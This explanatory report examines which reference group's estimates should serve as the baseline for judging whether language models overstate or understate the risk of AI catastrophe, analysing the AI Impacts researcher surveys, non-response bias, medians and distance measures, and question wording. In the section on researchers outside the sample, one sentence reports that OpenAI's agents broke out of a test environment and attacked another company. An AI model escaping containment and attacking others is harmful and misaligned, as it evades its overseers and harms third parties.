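# Choosing a baseline for judging whether language models overstate or understate AI risk

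## What it takes to say that a model overstates or understates AI risk

People ask large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, and the models often reply with a probability. Some readers will find an answer of 10% alarmist and others will find it complacent. Nobody knows the true probability, so anyone who calls the answer too high or too low is comparing it with some group's estimates, which serve as the reference baseline. The usual candidates are the estimates of machine-learning researchers, trained forecasters, AI safety researchers and the general public, and these differ widely.

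In September 2026 a figure of this kind set off a public dispute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems true to human intentions, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, thought 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", though International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also reports him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, called predictions of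 imminent extinction irresponsible.

The two sides were comparing the 10% with different things. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab can use a figure like that as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas ordinary people hear it as they would hear that a plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and almost nobody would board that plane.

Whether a model overstates or understates a risk depends on what its answer is compared with. Suppose a model puts the risk at 5%, while one group of people typically says 0.5% and another typically says 20%. The model overstates the risk tenfold relative to the first group and understates it fourfold relative to the second. Either verdict requires choosing an event, a time limit, a group of people, a summary of that group's answers and a measure of distance, and people often make these choices without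 noticing.

### The event and the time limit

Insiders call the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)", but they disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). A contributor to *Existential risk from AI survey results*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared several published figures and warned that most "aren't directly comparable" because their definitions differ.

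The most widely quoted question comes from the AI Impacts surveys, four surveys of authors at leading machine-learning venues. It asks for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A consistent person must give this at least as high a probability as extinction alone, and possibly a much higher one, since humanity might survive for a long time without control of its own future. Other questions set a minimum death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, has asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Extinction would satisfy both questions, but a bloodless and permanent loss of control would count only under the AI Impacts wording,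 and an AI-caused plague that killed a fifth of humanity before the rest recovered would count only under the Forecasting Research Institute's.

Many estimates are also conditional. Someone may think there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if developers build AI far beyond human ability, and a 50% chance that they build it. That person's unconditional estimate for this route to catastrophe is 30% of 50%, or 15%. The person could honestly report either 30% or 15%, and a model that gives a 20% estimate understates the risk compared with the first figure and overstates it compared with the second.

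The period a risk estimate covers is easy to misstate. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly reported Hubinger's estimate as covering "the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary above the article has "this decade", which leaves about four years. Confusing a decade with a century matters even more. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, because the chance of surviving all ten decades is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. Conversely, a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1% per decade.

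So two people can give the same number and disagree. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian report on the newest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, gives 10% as the median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment question. Hubinger's similar figure is a far stronger claim, because he was speaking of everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question also allowed for disempowerment and set no date.

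### Whose estimates count

Each of the four groups has a different reason to be heard.

Machine-learning researchers offer technical knowledge of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, argues that their familiarity with the technology and its past progress puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess about its future. It also acknowledges that they are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and that specialists in many subjects have forecast badly.

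The case for using superforecasters as a baseline is their record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute presented its 2022 tournament in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which describes superforecasters and subject experts as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future" and specifies that the superforecasters earned their record over short time horizons. Whether skill at predicting events a year or two away carries over to an unprecedented event decades away is an open question.

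AI safety researchers, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, have spent the most time on the question. They know the arguments and have usually heard the objections. But people who already think the danger is great are more likely to take up the work, so their estimates may reflect who entered the field as much as what they learned there. Grace and colleagues also found that ordinary machine-learning researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, or worry may have led them to think about it, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

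Public opinion has a democratic claim to be the baseline, since everyone would bear the consequences. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed in October 2025 thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Researchers tend to discount such fears. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the researchers they surveyed how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, about 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

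Technical knowledge, a forecasting record and long study are reasons to think a group is more likely to be right, whereas democratic standing is a reason to give people a say in what society does about the risk, even if their estimates are poor. A model that departs from public opinion may still be accurate, so a developer who wants accuracy needs another reason to use the public as a baseline.

The boundaries of a group matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that put a nearly identical version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question to the audience of an event on the subject. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience was self-selected, and the wording, answer format and date also differed somewhat, so the gap does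 not cleanly measure a difference between groups, but it does show how much a baseline can depend on who is surveyed. A baseline can also change over time. The researchers' median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the next survey, so a model that answered 10% throughout would have gone from double the baseline to matching it.

### One number for many answers

Comparing a model with a group usually requires combining many answers into one, called a pooled estimate. The two common ways to do this are to take the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number, or the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted (or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of answers is even).

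Suppose ten people gave these answers: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10%, 16%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16%, more than three times as high. The two highest answers account for most of the difference. Without them, the mean would be 5% and the median 3%. Low answers can't lower the mean as much as high answers raise it, because no answer can be below 0%.

Surveys about AI risk have produced mean estimates well above the median. The 1,321 researchers who answered a question about human extinction or disempowerment in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% and a mean of 7% from a 2019 survey that asked how likely it was that AI able to outdo humans at every task would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity.

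Whether the median or the mean is the better summary depends on what one thinks of the high answers. The median describes the typical member of the group and hardly changes if a few people misread the question. On another question in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings because they received many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected. But the median would also be the same if the person who said 80% had said 7%, which is a drawback if that person has thought hard and may be right. Someone who considers each of the ten people equally likely to be right should bet at 16%, the mean.

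A percentile preserves more information about the spread of answers than a median or mean does. The 70th percentile of a set of answers is the value that 70% of them do not exceed. A model that answers 10% is at the 70th percentile of the ten invented answers, which is above the median and below the mean, and many individuals gave similar answers. In the real 2023 survey, the middle half of the researchers' answers spanned 19 percentage points around a median of 5%. A model that said 10% would have doubled the median but still been well inside that middle half, so saying that it overstated the risk would be a strong claim.

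### How far apart is far?

Which group a model is closer to can depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and both measures are sensible. In the earlier example, the model's estimate is 5%, one group's is 0.5% and another's is 20%. In percentage points, the model is closer to the first group (4.5 points away) than to the second (15 points away). As a ratio, it is closer to the second, because its estimate is ten times the first group's and a quarter of the second's.

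Percentage points suit a question about stakes, because expected harm rises in proportion to probability. Ratios suit a question about judgement at the low end of the scale, where 0.5% and 5% are very different opinions but only 4.5 points apart. Statisticians often prefer ratios of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 0.5% is 1 to 199. For small probabilities, the ratio of the odds is close to the ratio of the probabilities. Near certainty the two ratios differ widely, since 99% is only 1.1 times 90%, but odds of 99 to 1 are 11 times odds of 9 to 1. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a few individual estimates above 95%, so the choice of ratio matters in this debate.

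Some measures compare whole sets of answers rather than summaries such as the median. The Wasserstein metric is the average distance the answers in one set would have to move to match the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any point on the scale, between the shares of the two sets that lie at or below that point. *Forecasting AI Progress* uses both to compare researchers' forecasts from 2016 and 2019. Suppose a model answers 5% ten times in a row, showing none of the disagreement among the ten invented people. Both medians are 5%, but the Wasserstein distance is 14.4 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 50 points, because half of the people gave answers below 5% and the model never did.

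### Why outcomes cannot settle it yet

Most forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If it rains on about one in ten of the days to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated, and no reference group is needed to judge this. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way. Gold (2026) writes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, made the related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof.

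Waiting to see whether extinction happens would do little to show which forecasts are better, and nobody would be left to compare them if it did happen. Suppose an observer gives equal credence to a group that puts extinction by 2036 at 0.5% and a group that puts it at 20%. If humanity survives to 2036, the first group will have given that outcome a probability of 99.5% and the second 80%. By Bayes' rule, the observer should then favour the first group by only about 55 to 45.

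One could instead compare the groups' accuracy on questions that resolve sooner and trust whichever group does better. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. Thirty-eight of those questions now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own field were almost equally accurate on them. Accuracy on these questions also had no detectable correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The next batch of outcomes is due in 2030. Until then, the tournament gives little reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones.

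Gold concludes that people should stop stating such numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* grants that no "objective" probability is available but still defends subjective estimates as inputs to policy, which has to weigh the risk somehow. If Gold is right that no probability of AI catastrophe has any basis, then a critic has no basis for saying that a model's 10% is too high. The critic can fairly object only to the model giving a number at all.

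### Why the choice of baseline matters

Unlike a researcher who posts an estimate as one voice in an argument, an assistant gives its estimate to very many people in private, often with nobody present to disagree. Kauk (2026) put the extinction-or-disempowerment question to 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and warns that such systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. Gold worries that lay people who hear "10%" from the head of a safety team will assume it is an expert estimate, and a fluent answer from an assistant could easily leave the same impression.

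Developers shape a model's answer by choosing its training text and the later corrections that teach it how to respond, whether or not anyone at the company thinks about AI risk while doing so. They also have an interest in the result, and outsiders suspect them both of exaggerating the danger and of playing it down. The Los Angeles Times article quotes cynics who think that the big companies advertise the dangers to attract regulation that would hamper new competitors. Coxon charged that executives soften their language in public and admit their fear in private. A developer could face either accusation if its model's estimate is 10%, and it would still face accusations if the estimate is 1%. If the developer names its baseline, critics can at least ask the model the same question, measure how far its answer is from the baseline, and argue about whether the developer picked the right people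 for the comparison.

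## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The risk figures that headlines attribute to "AI researchers" usually come from the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has kept its questions largely the same since the first round in 2016. A critic who says that a model departs from expert opinion is probably thinking of these figures. Some objections to the headline medians of 5% and 10% are strong, and others are weak.

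### Invitations, payment and questions

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 they added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and invited everyone who had published in any of the six venues in the previous year and whose address they could find. They contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

The next survey, in December 2024, went to authors at the same six venues. Portfolio reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. They then removed 472 of the replies, nearly a quarter, because they had invited those people by mistake, and analysed the remaining 1,580. They published the results in September 2026. The project's page for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 survey had about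 1,200 more respondents.

Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that, to recruit respondents, the organisers announce the survey in advance, pay people to take part (she mentions $50 each) and send many reminders. They also keep the invitation deliberately vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that researchers with no interest in extinction would be about as likely to open it as those who worry about it a great deal.

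The full questionnaire is too long for one sitting, so the organisers put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, and each group is a fair sample of the whole. In 2023, they asked about half of the 2,778 respondents the general extinction-or-disempowerment question, and 1,321 answered it. The other half got one of two close variants, one of which adds a hundred-year limit. The low count has confused readers because it looks as if half the respondents skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any normal question was 90%.

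In a second type of question, respondents gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the latter. About 95% or more of the respondents answered some version of each type of question. Half of them had considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up.

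### Four rounds of results

The table gives the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome for 2016 and 2022, and the median answer to the general extinction-or-disempowerment question for 2024. Both questions had a median of 5% in 2023.

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Median chance of catastrophe | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
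| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Researchers in the first round expressed both hope and worry, as did those in later rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported median probabilities of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one. (These are five separate medians, so they need not add up to 100%.) The median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5% in the 2022 round, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

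The median risk estimate was 5% again in 2023. This is more surprising, because respondents now expected high-level machine intelligence 14 years sooner than respondents had in 2016, and less time to prepare might be expected to mean more danger. Perhaps researchers did not see it that way, or perhaps the median was too coarse to show the change. People answering such questions like round numbers, and in 2023 so many chose exactly 5% that the 45th percentile was also 5%.

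The median is also a blunt measure of the rise that followed. On the general question, it doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the 2024 survey, gives the same median as Portfolio and a mean of 18%.

Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If two dozen of that majority had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, since the mean rose too, but saying that "the experts doubled their estimate" exaggerates a modest shift. It would be unwise to call a model complacent for answering 5% when so few replies could change that verdict.

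### How far researchers disagree

The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the spread for December 2024: 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th. So a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and at most about a quarter could have answered exactly 0%. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents answered 25% or more. The middle half of the answers covered 24 percentage points, up from 19 the year before. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is hardly an exaggeration for this question, since the 75th percentile is 25 times the 25th.

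Against the 2024 answers, then, a model starts to look unusual only if it goes below 1% or above 25%.

Individual researchers were also uncertain. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that the field had few confident optimists or confident pessimists. So a model that reported only the median risk of extinction would leave out that most respondents thought AI more likely to turn out well than badly.

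Respondents shared a worry but did not agree on a policy. The organisers asked what worldwide pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a "much slower" pace grew from 5% to 9%, a large relative change in a small group. Respondents agreed far more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

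Respondents were also more troubled by misinformation than by extinction. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Still, 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, a scenario that many people outside the field regard as science fiction.

### Who replies and who does not

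Most of the debate about these surveys concerns non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. After Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter doubted the value of any survey with a 15% response rate. The commenter argued that many AI researchers did not seem very concerned about the risks, so they might never have opened the survey, and their answers would have been different.

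AI Impacts replies in part that a 15% response rate is not unusual. It cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A later University College London survey, which recruited AI researchers in much the same way, had a response rate of 4%. The 15% rate is not unusual, but the sample could still be skewed, depending on how much more readily worried researchers replied.

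The spread of answers in 2024 allows a rough estimate of how strong the bias would have to be. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. For the median among everyone invited to be as low as 1%, such people would have to make up half of those invited, and so be only a third as likely to reply as their colleagues. That would be a very strong effect for an invitation that does not mention risk. However, almost any bias toward replies from more worried researchers would be enough to account for a true median slightly below 10%, because only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. Non-response could therefore easily have raised the median slightly, but it is unlikely to have produced a median of 10% in a field that considers the risk negligible.

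People might also have left after opening the survey and seeing its topic, but few did. About 15% of those who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any. However, they could see only the first three pages before having to answer something, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In Grace's worst case, the 5% who left early were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

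A more specific concern is that AI safety researchers are overrepresented among respondents. Grace concedes that they probably reply more often than others. She has heard of their enthusiasm, and a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But she doubts that there are enough of them to matter. When asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them were safety researchers who answered above the median, removing them would make the new median the answer originally at roughly the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

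The best check uses the respondents who had thought least about the matter. They said they had given it "very little" thought or "a little", meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, so they had no strong reason to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to sound an alarm. Their median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

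This is compatible with the finding that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, because when many answers cluster at 5%, the median can stay there while the upper part of the distribution shifts. The check rules out the possibility that a committed minority produced the 5% by itself. But researchers who have barely thought about the subject may pick a small round number because the question seems to call for one, in which case their 5% is weak evidence that they hold any particular belief. The check also used 2023 data, so it doesn't support the following year's 10% figure.

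Other response biases do not all point the same way. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, though, so the effect on the totals is small. Researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and they gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would, if anything, have raised the overall estimate. Grace also knows of a few researchers who avoided the survey because of their views. A tiny informal poll put such people at around 10% of non-respondents, which she thinks is too high.

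### The organisers' own views

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different complaint, about who runs the survey. Critics pointed to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement regard advanced AI as a leading threat to humanity. The critics argued that if the organisers already believe in the danger, one should expect their results to support that belief.

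This kind of bias could enter through the choice of respondents or the choice of questions, and Grace's replies deal mainly with the first. The organisers have sent invitations under different logos and affiliations and got similar response rates. People in industry and people who studied in the United States are presumably more likely to recognise the organisers' names than academics or people who studied elsewhere, but in 2023 all these groups had medians of at least 5%. Grace also says that money for this work has been easy to find, that a lot of it goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then skew the survey to please a donor.

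These are decent answers to concerns about recruitment, but less so to concerns about the questionnaire, since people who care about extinction will write more questions about it than others would. The 2016 questionnaire included an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI. The excerpt could have influenced anyone who read it before giving a risk estimate.

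The organisers asked test respondents to think aloud while answering, to catch misunderstandings, and put several versions of important questions to different random groups. In 2023, all the versions that mentioned extinction had medians of 5% or 10%. This makes small changes of wording less of a concern, but the same organisers wrote all the versions, and all of them asked directly about the same kind of event.

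### Researchers as forecasters

Even a perfectly representative sample of researchers might forecast poorly. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and the survey answers about timing give some evidence of it. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves to get the dates in the table.

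The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 (the organisers' recalculated figure for the 2022 survey) to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched during that year, but a group that changes its mind so quickly either missed something in 2022 or overreacted in 2023. When the organisers asked in 2024 about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2098 instead of 2042, although the two events sound almost the same.

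*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, leaves open whether the shorter forecasts are a real response to progress or reflect people's long-standing tendency to expect human-level AI in roughly 15 to 25 years, whenever they are asked. The 2024 respondents' forecast of 18 years fits that tendency, but the 2016 forecast of 45 years does not, which is slight evidence that the respondents were responding to progress.

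Grace's *FAQ* discusses the concern that people who seldom think in probabilities may write 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. Respondents were evidently able to give small numbers, since a quarter of them answered 1% or less in 2024, but the replies don't show how many of those who wrote 5% meant one chance in twenty and how many meant "hardly any".

Grace does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, but she thinks they are worth having for two reasons. People have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys disprove this even if every individual number is a guess. She would also rather base policy on the guesses of many relatively well-informed people than on the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be in charge.

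Both reasons seem right, but how they apply depends on what the user is asking. If the user wants to know what machine-learning researchers think, the answer "about 5% to 10% at the median, with enormous disagreement" reports the surveys correctly, and the answer that researchers dismiss the danger is wrong. The surveys are much weaker evidence about the actual risk, so a model that can report them accurately could still have grounds to put that risk at 1% or 30%.

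### Researchers outside the sample

The organisers find people through their publications, so they miss those who do not publish. The most important gap is at the frontier companies, the handful of firms that build the most capable systems, because their researchers have the closest view of the newest systems. According to Portfolio, the organisers think these researchers are probably underrepresented, since the firms have published less and less at the six venues in recent years.

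Surveys of published researchers miss frontier staff who no longer publish, and it is unclear which way this pushes the estimates. Frontier staff know things that outsiders do not, and they have chosen to work on the technology, which may mean they fear it less or think it too important to leave to others. The medians of at least 5% among industry respondents in 2023 help little, because only people who still publish were surveyed.

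Interviews can't fill the gap either. The non-profit Palisade Research has released conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom speak openly about extinction. But Smartmania points out that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that a disproportionate number came from safety teams.

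Researchers answered the 2024 survey in December 2024, 21 months before its results came out and before a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. Anyone who compares a current model with this baseline is comparing it with what researchers thought before that attack.

### Two smaller surveys

In 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds, Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers and found a median probability of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome. AI Impacts cited this in 2022 alongside its own figure of 5%, as a result on a similar question. If 2% is closer to what researchers believed, a model answering 5% would have overstated their fears in those years. But the 2019 survey was run only once, before ChatGPT, so it is unknown whether its respondents' answers would have changed, whereas AI Impacts got 5% in three separate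 rounds.

Although Zhang's respondents gave a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of them wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The 2019 questionnaire described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so respondents could support it without thinking about extinction.

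The newest survey, by the publication Cybernews, questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning was eligible, including preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account, reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity, while 9.7% expected an extremely negative one.

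Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, adds that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. Opinion may have hardened after the events of 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions of different people, and the Cybernews one is very small. Even if its respondents were a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be about plus or minus ten percentage points, and the 9.7% who expected an extremely negative effect were only ten people. The Cybernews survey is also of little use for judging a model that answers with a probability, because "very plausible" could mean 10% to one researcher and 60% to another.

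## How the wording and form of a question change the answer

Asking for a number avoids the vagueness of "very plausible", but the numbers researchers give also depend on the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The AI Impacts surveys test this by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the versions. If two versions ask for essentially the same thing, that difference is a framing effect.

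### Every task or every occupation

The largest difference is in dates. Some respondents say when they expect high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. Others say when they expect "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

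The table gives the year by which each round of researchers put the chance at 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the date when machines can do every occupation should be about the same as the date when they can do every task, or earlier. Respondents have always put the date for occupations more than half a century after the date for tasks.

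Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The question about occupations also came last in a series. Respondents first said when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking about a hard case when they reached the question about all occupations. In 2023 the most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77), so many people seem to have picked work much like their own.

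It is hard to say which date better reflects what researchers believe. Someone who has just thought of a hard case may give a better answer, because "every occupation" includes the hard cases, but they may also give that one case too much weight. The organisers also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance while they had worked in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many areas must reach human level before AI can do everything.

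The same survey therefore gives two baselines for judging a model's forecasts. A model's prediction of human-level AI by 2045 is within three years of the 2024 respondents' forecast when the question asks about tasks, but 53 years earlier than their forecast when it asks about occupations.

### A year or a probability

The organisers also vary the form of the answer. They ask half the respondents how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They ask the other half how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years (10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence). Each person gives three points that pair a date with a probability, and a person with settled beliefs would give points on the same curve whichever form they received.

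In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, or about 2040. Those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the answers of the two groups, which had 875 and 837 members. If the organisers had used only one form of the question, the published date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later.

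This 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which the organisers presented as a main finding. The fall still seems real, because even the later of the two 2023 estimates was sooner than the 37 years in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which combined both forms. The organisers also found a significant drop when they compared only people who had answered in the same form. Asking for probabilities produced later dates in 2016 and 2022 too, so the effect is at least consistent across the surveys.

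One plausible cause is that people asked to name the year when an event reaches a 90% chance must assume that it will eventually become almost certain. People who doubt this can more easily show it by giving low probabilities for all three dates. Some of those asked for years wrote "never" or "infinity", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years.

People can misread questions that ask for probabilities. In one survey of published AI researchers, about 200 of some 2,750 respondents (7%) gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later. These answers were inconsistent, because an event with a 30% chance of happening within ten years has at least a 30% chance within twenty. Some of these respondents gave three figures that added up to 100, apparently because they thought they were dividing 100% among three periods. The organisers removed the inconsistent answers. Less technical groups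 probably make such mistakes more often.

Some changes of wording have no visible effect. In 2023 the organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups, 1,329 people in all, gave practically the same answers, even though the example might have been expected to appeal to people who care more about present harms than distant ones.

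### Four questions about catastrophe

Every respondent assigns probabilities to five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, which must add up to 100%. Each respondent also gets one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment. The general version covers catastrophe from "future AI advances" and has no time limit. The loss-of-control version covers the same catastrophe only if it is caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

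These are the results for 2023:

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median answer for extinction caused by people losing control of AI was twice as high as the median for extinction caused by AI advances. This is odd because the first event can't be more probable than the second, which includes it. AI advances could also cause extinction without any loss of control, if people destroyed themselves with AI that does exactly what they tell it to.

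Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions. But if everyone's beliefs were consistent, the group asked about the narrower event should have given lower answers, apart from chance. One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story feels more likely than a broad category because it is easier to picture. Another is that some respondents misread the question as a conditional one, and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if people could not control advanced AI. That probability could reasonably be higher.

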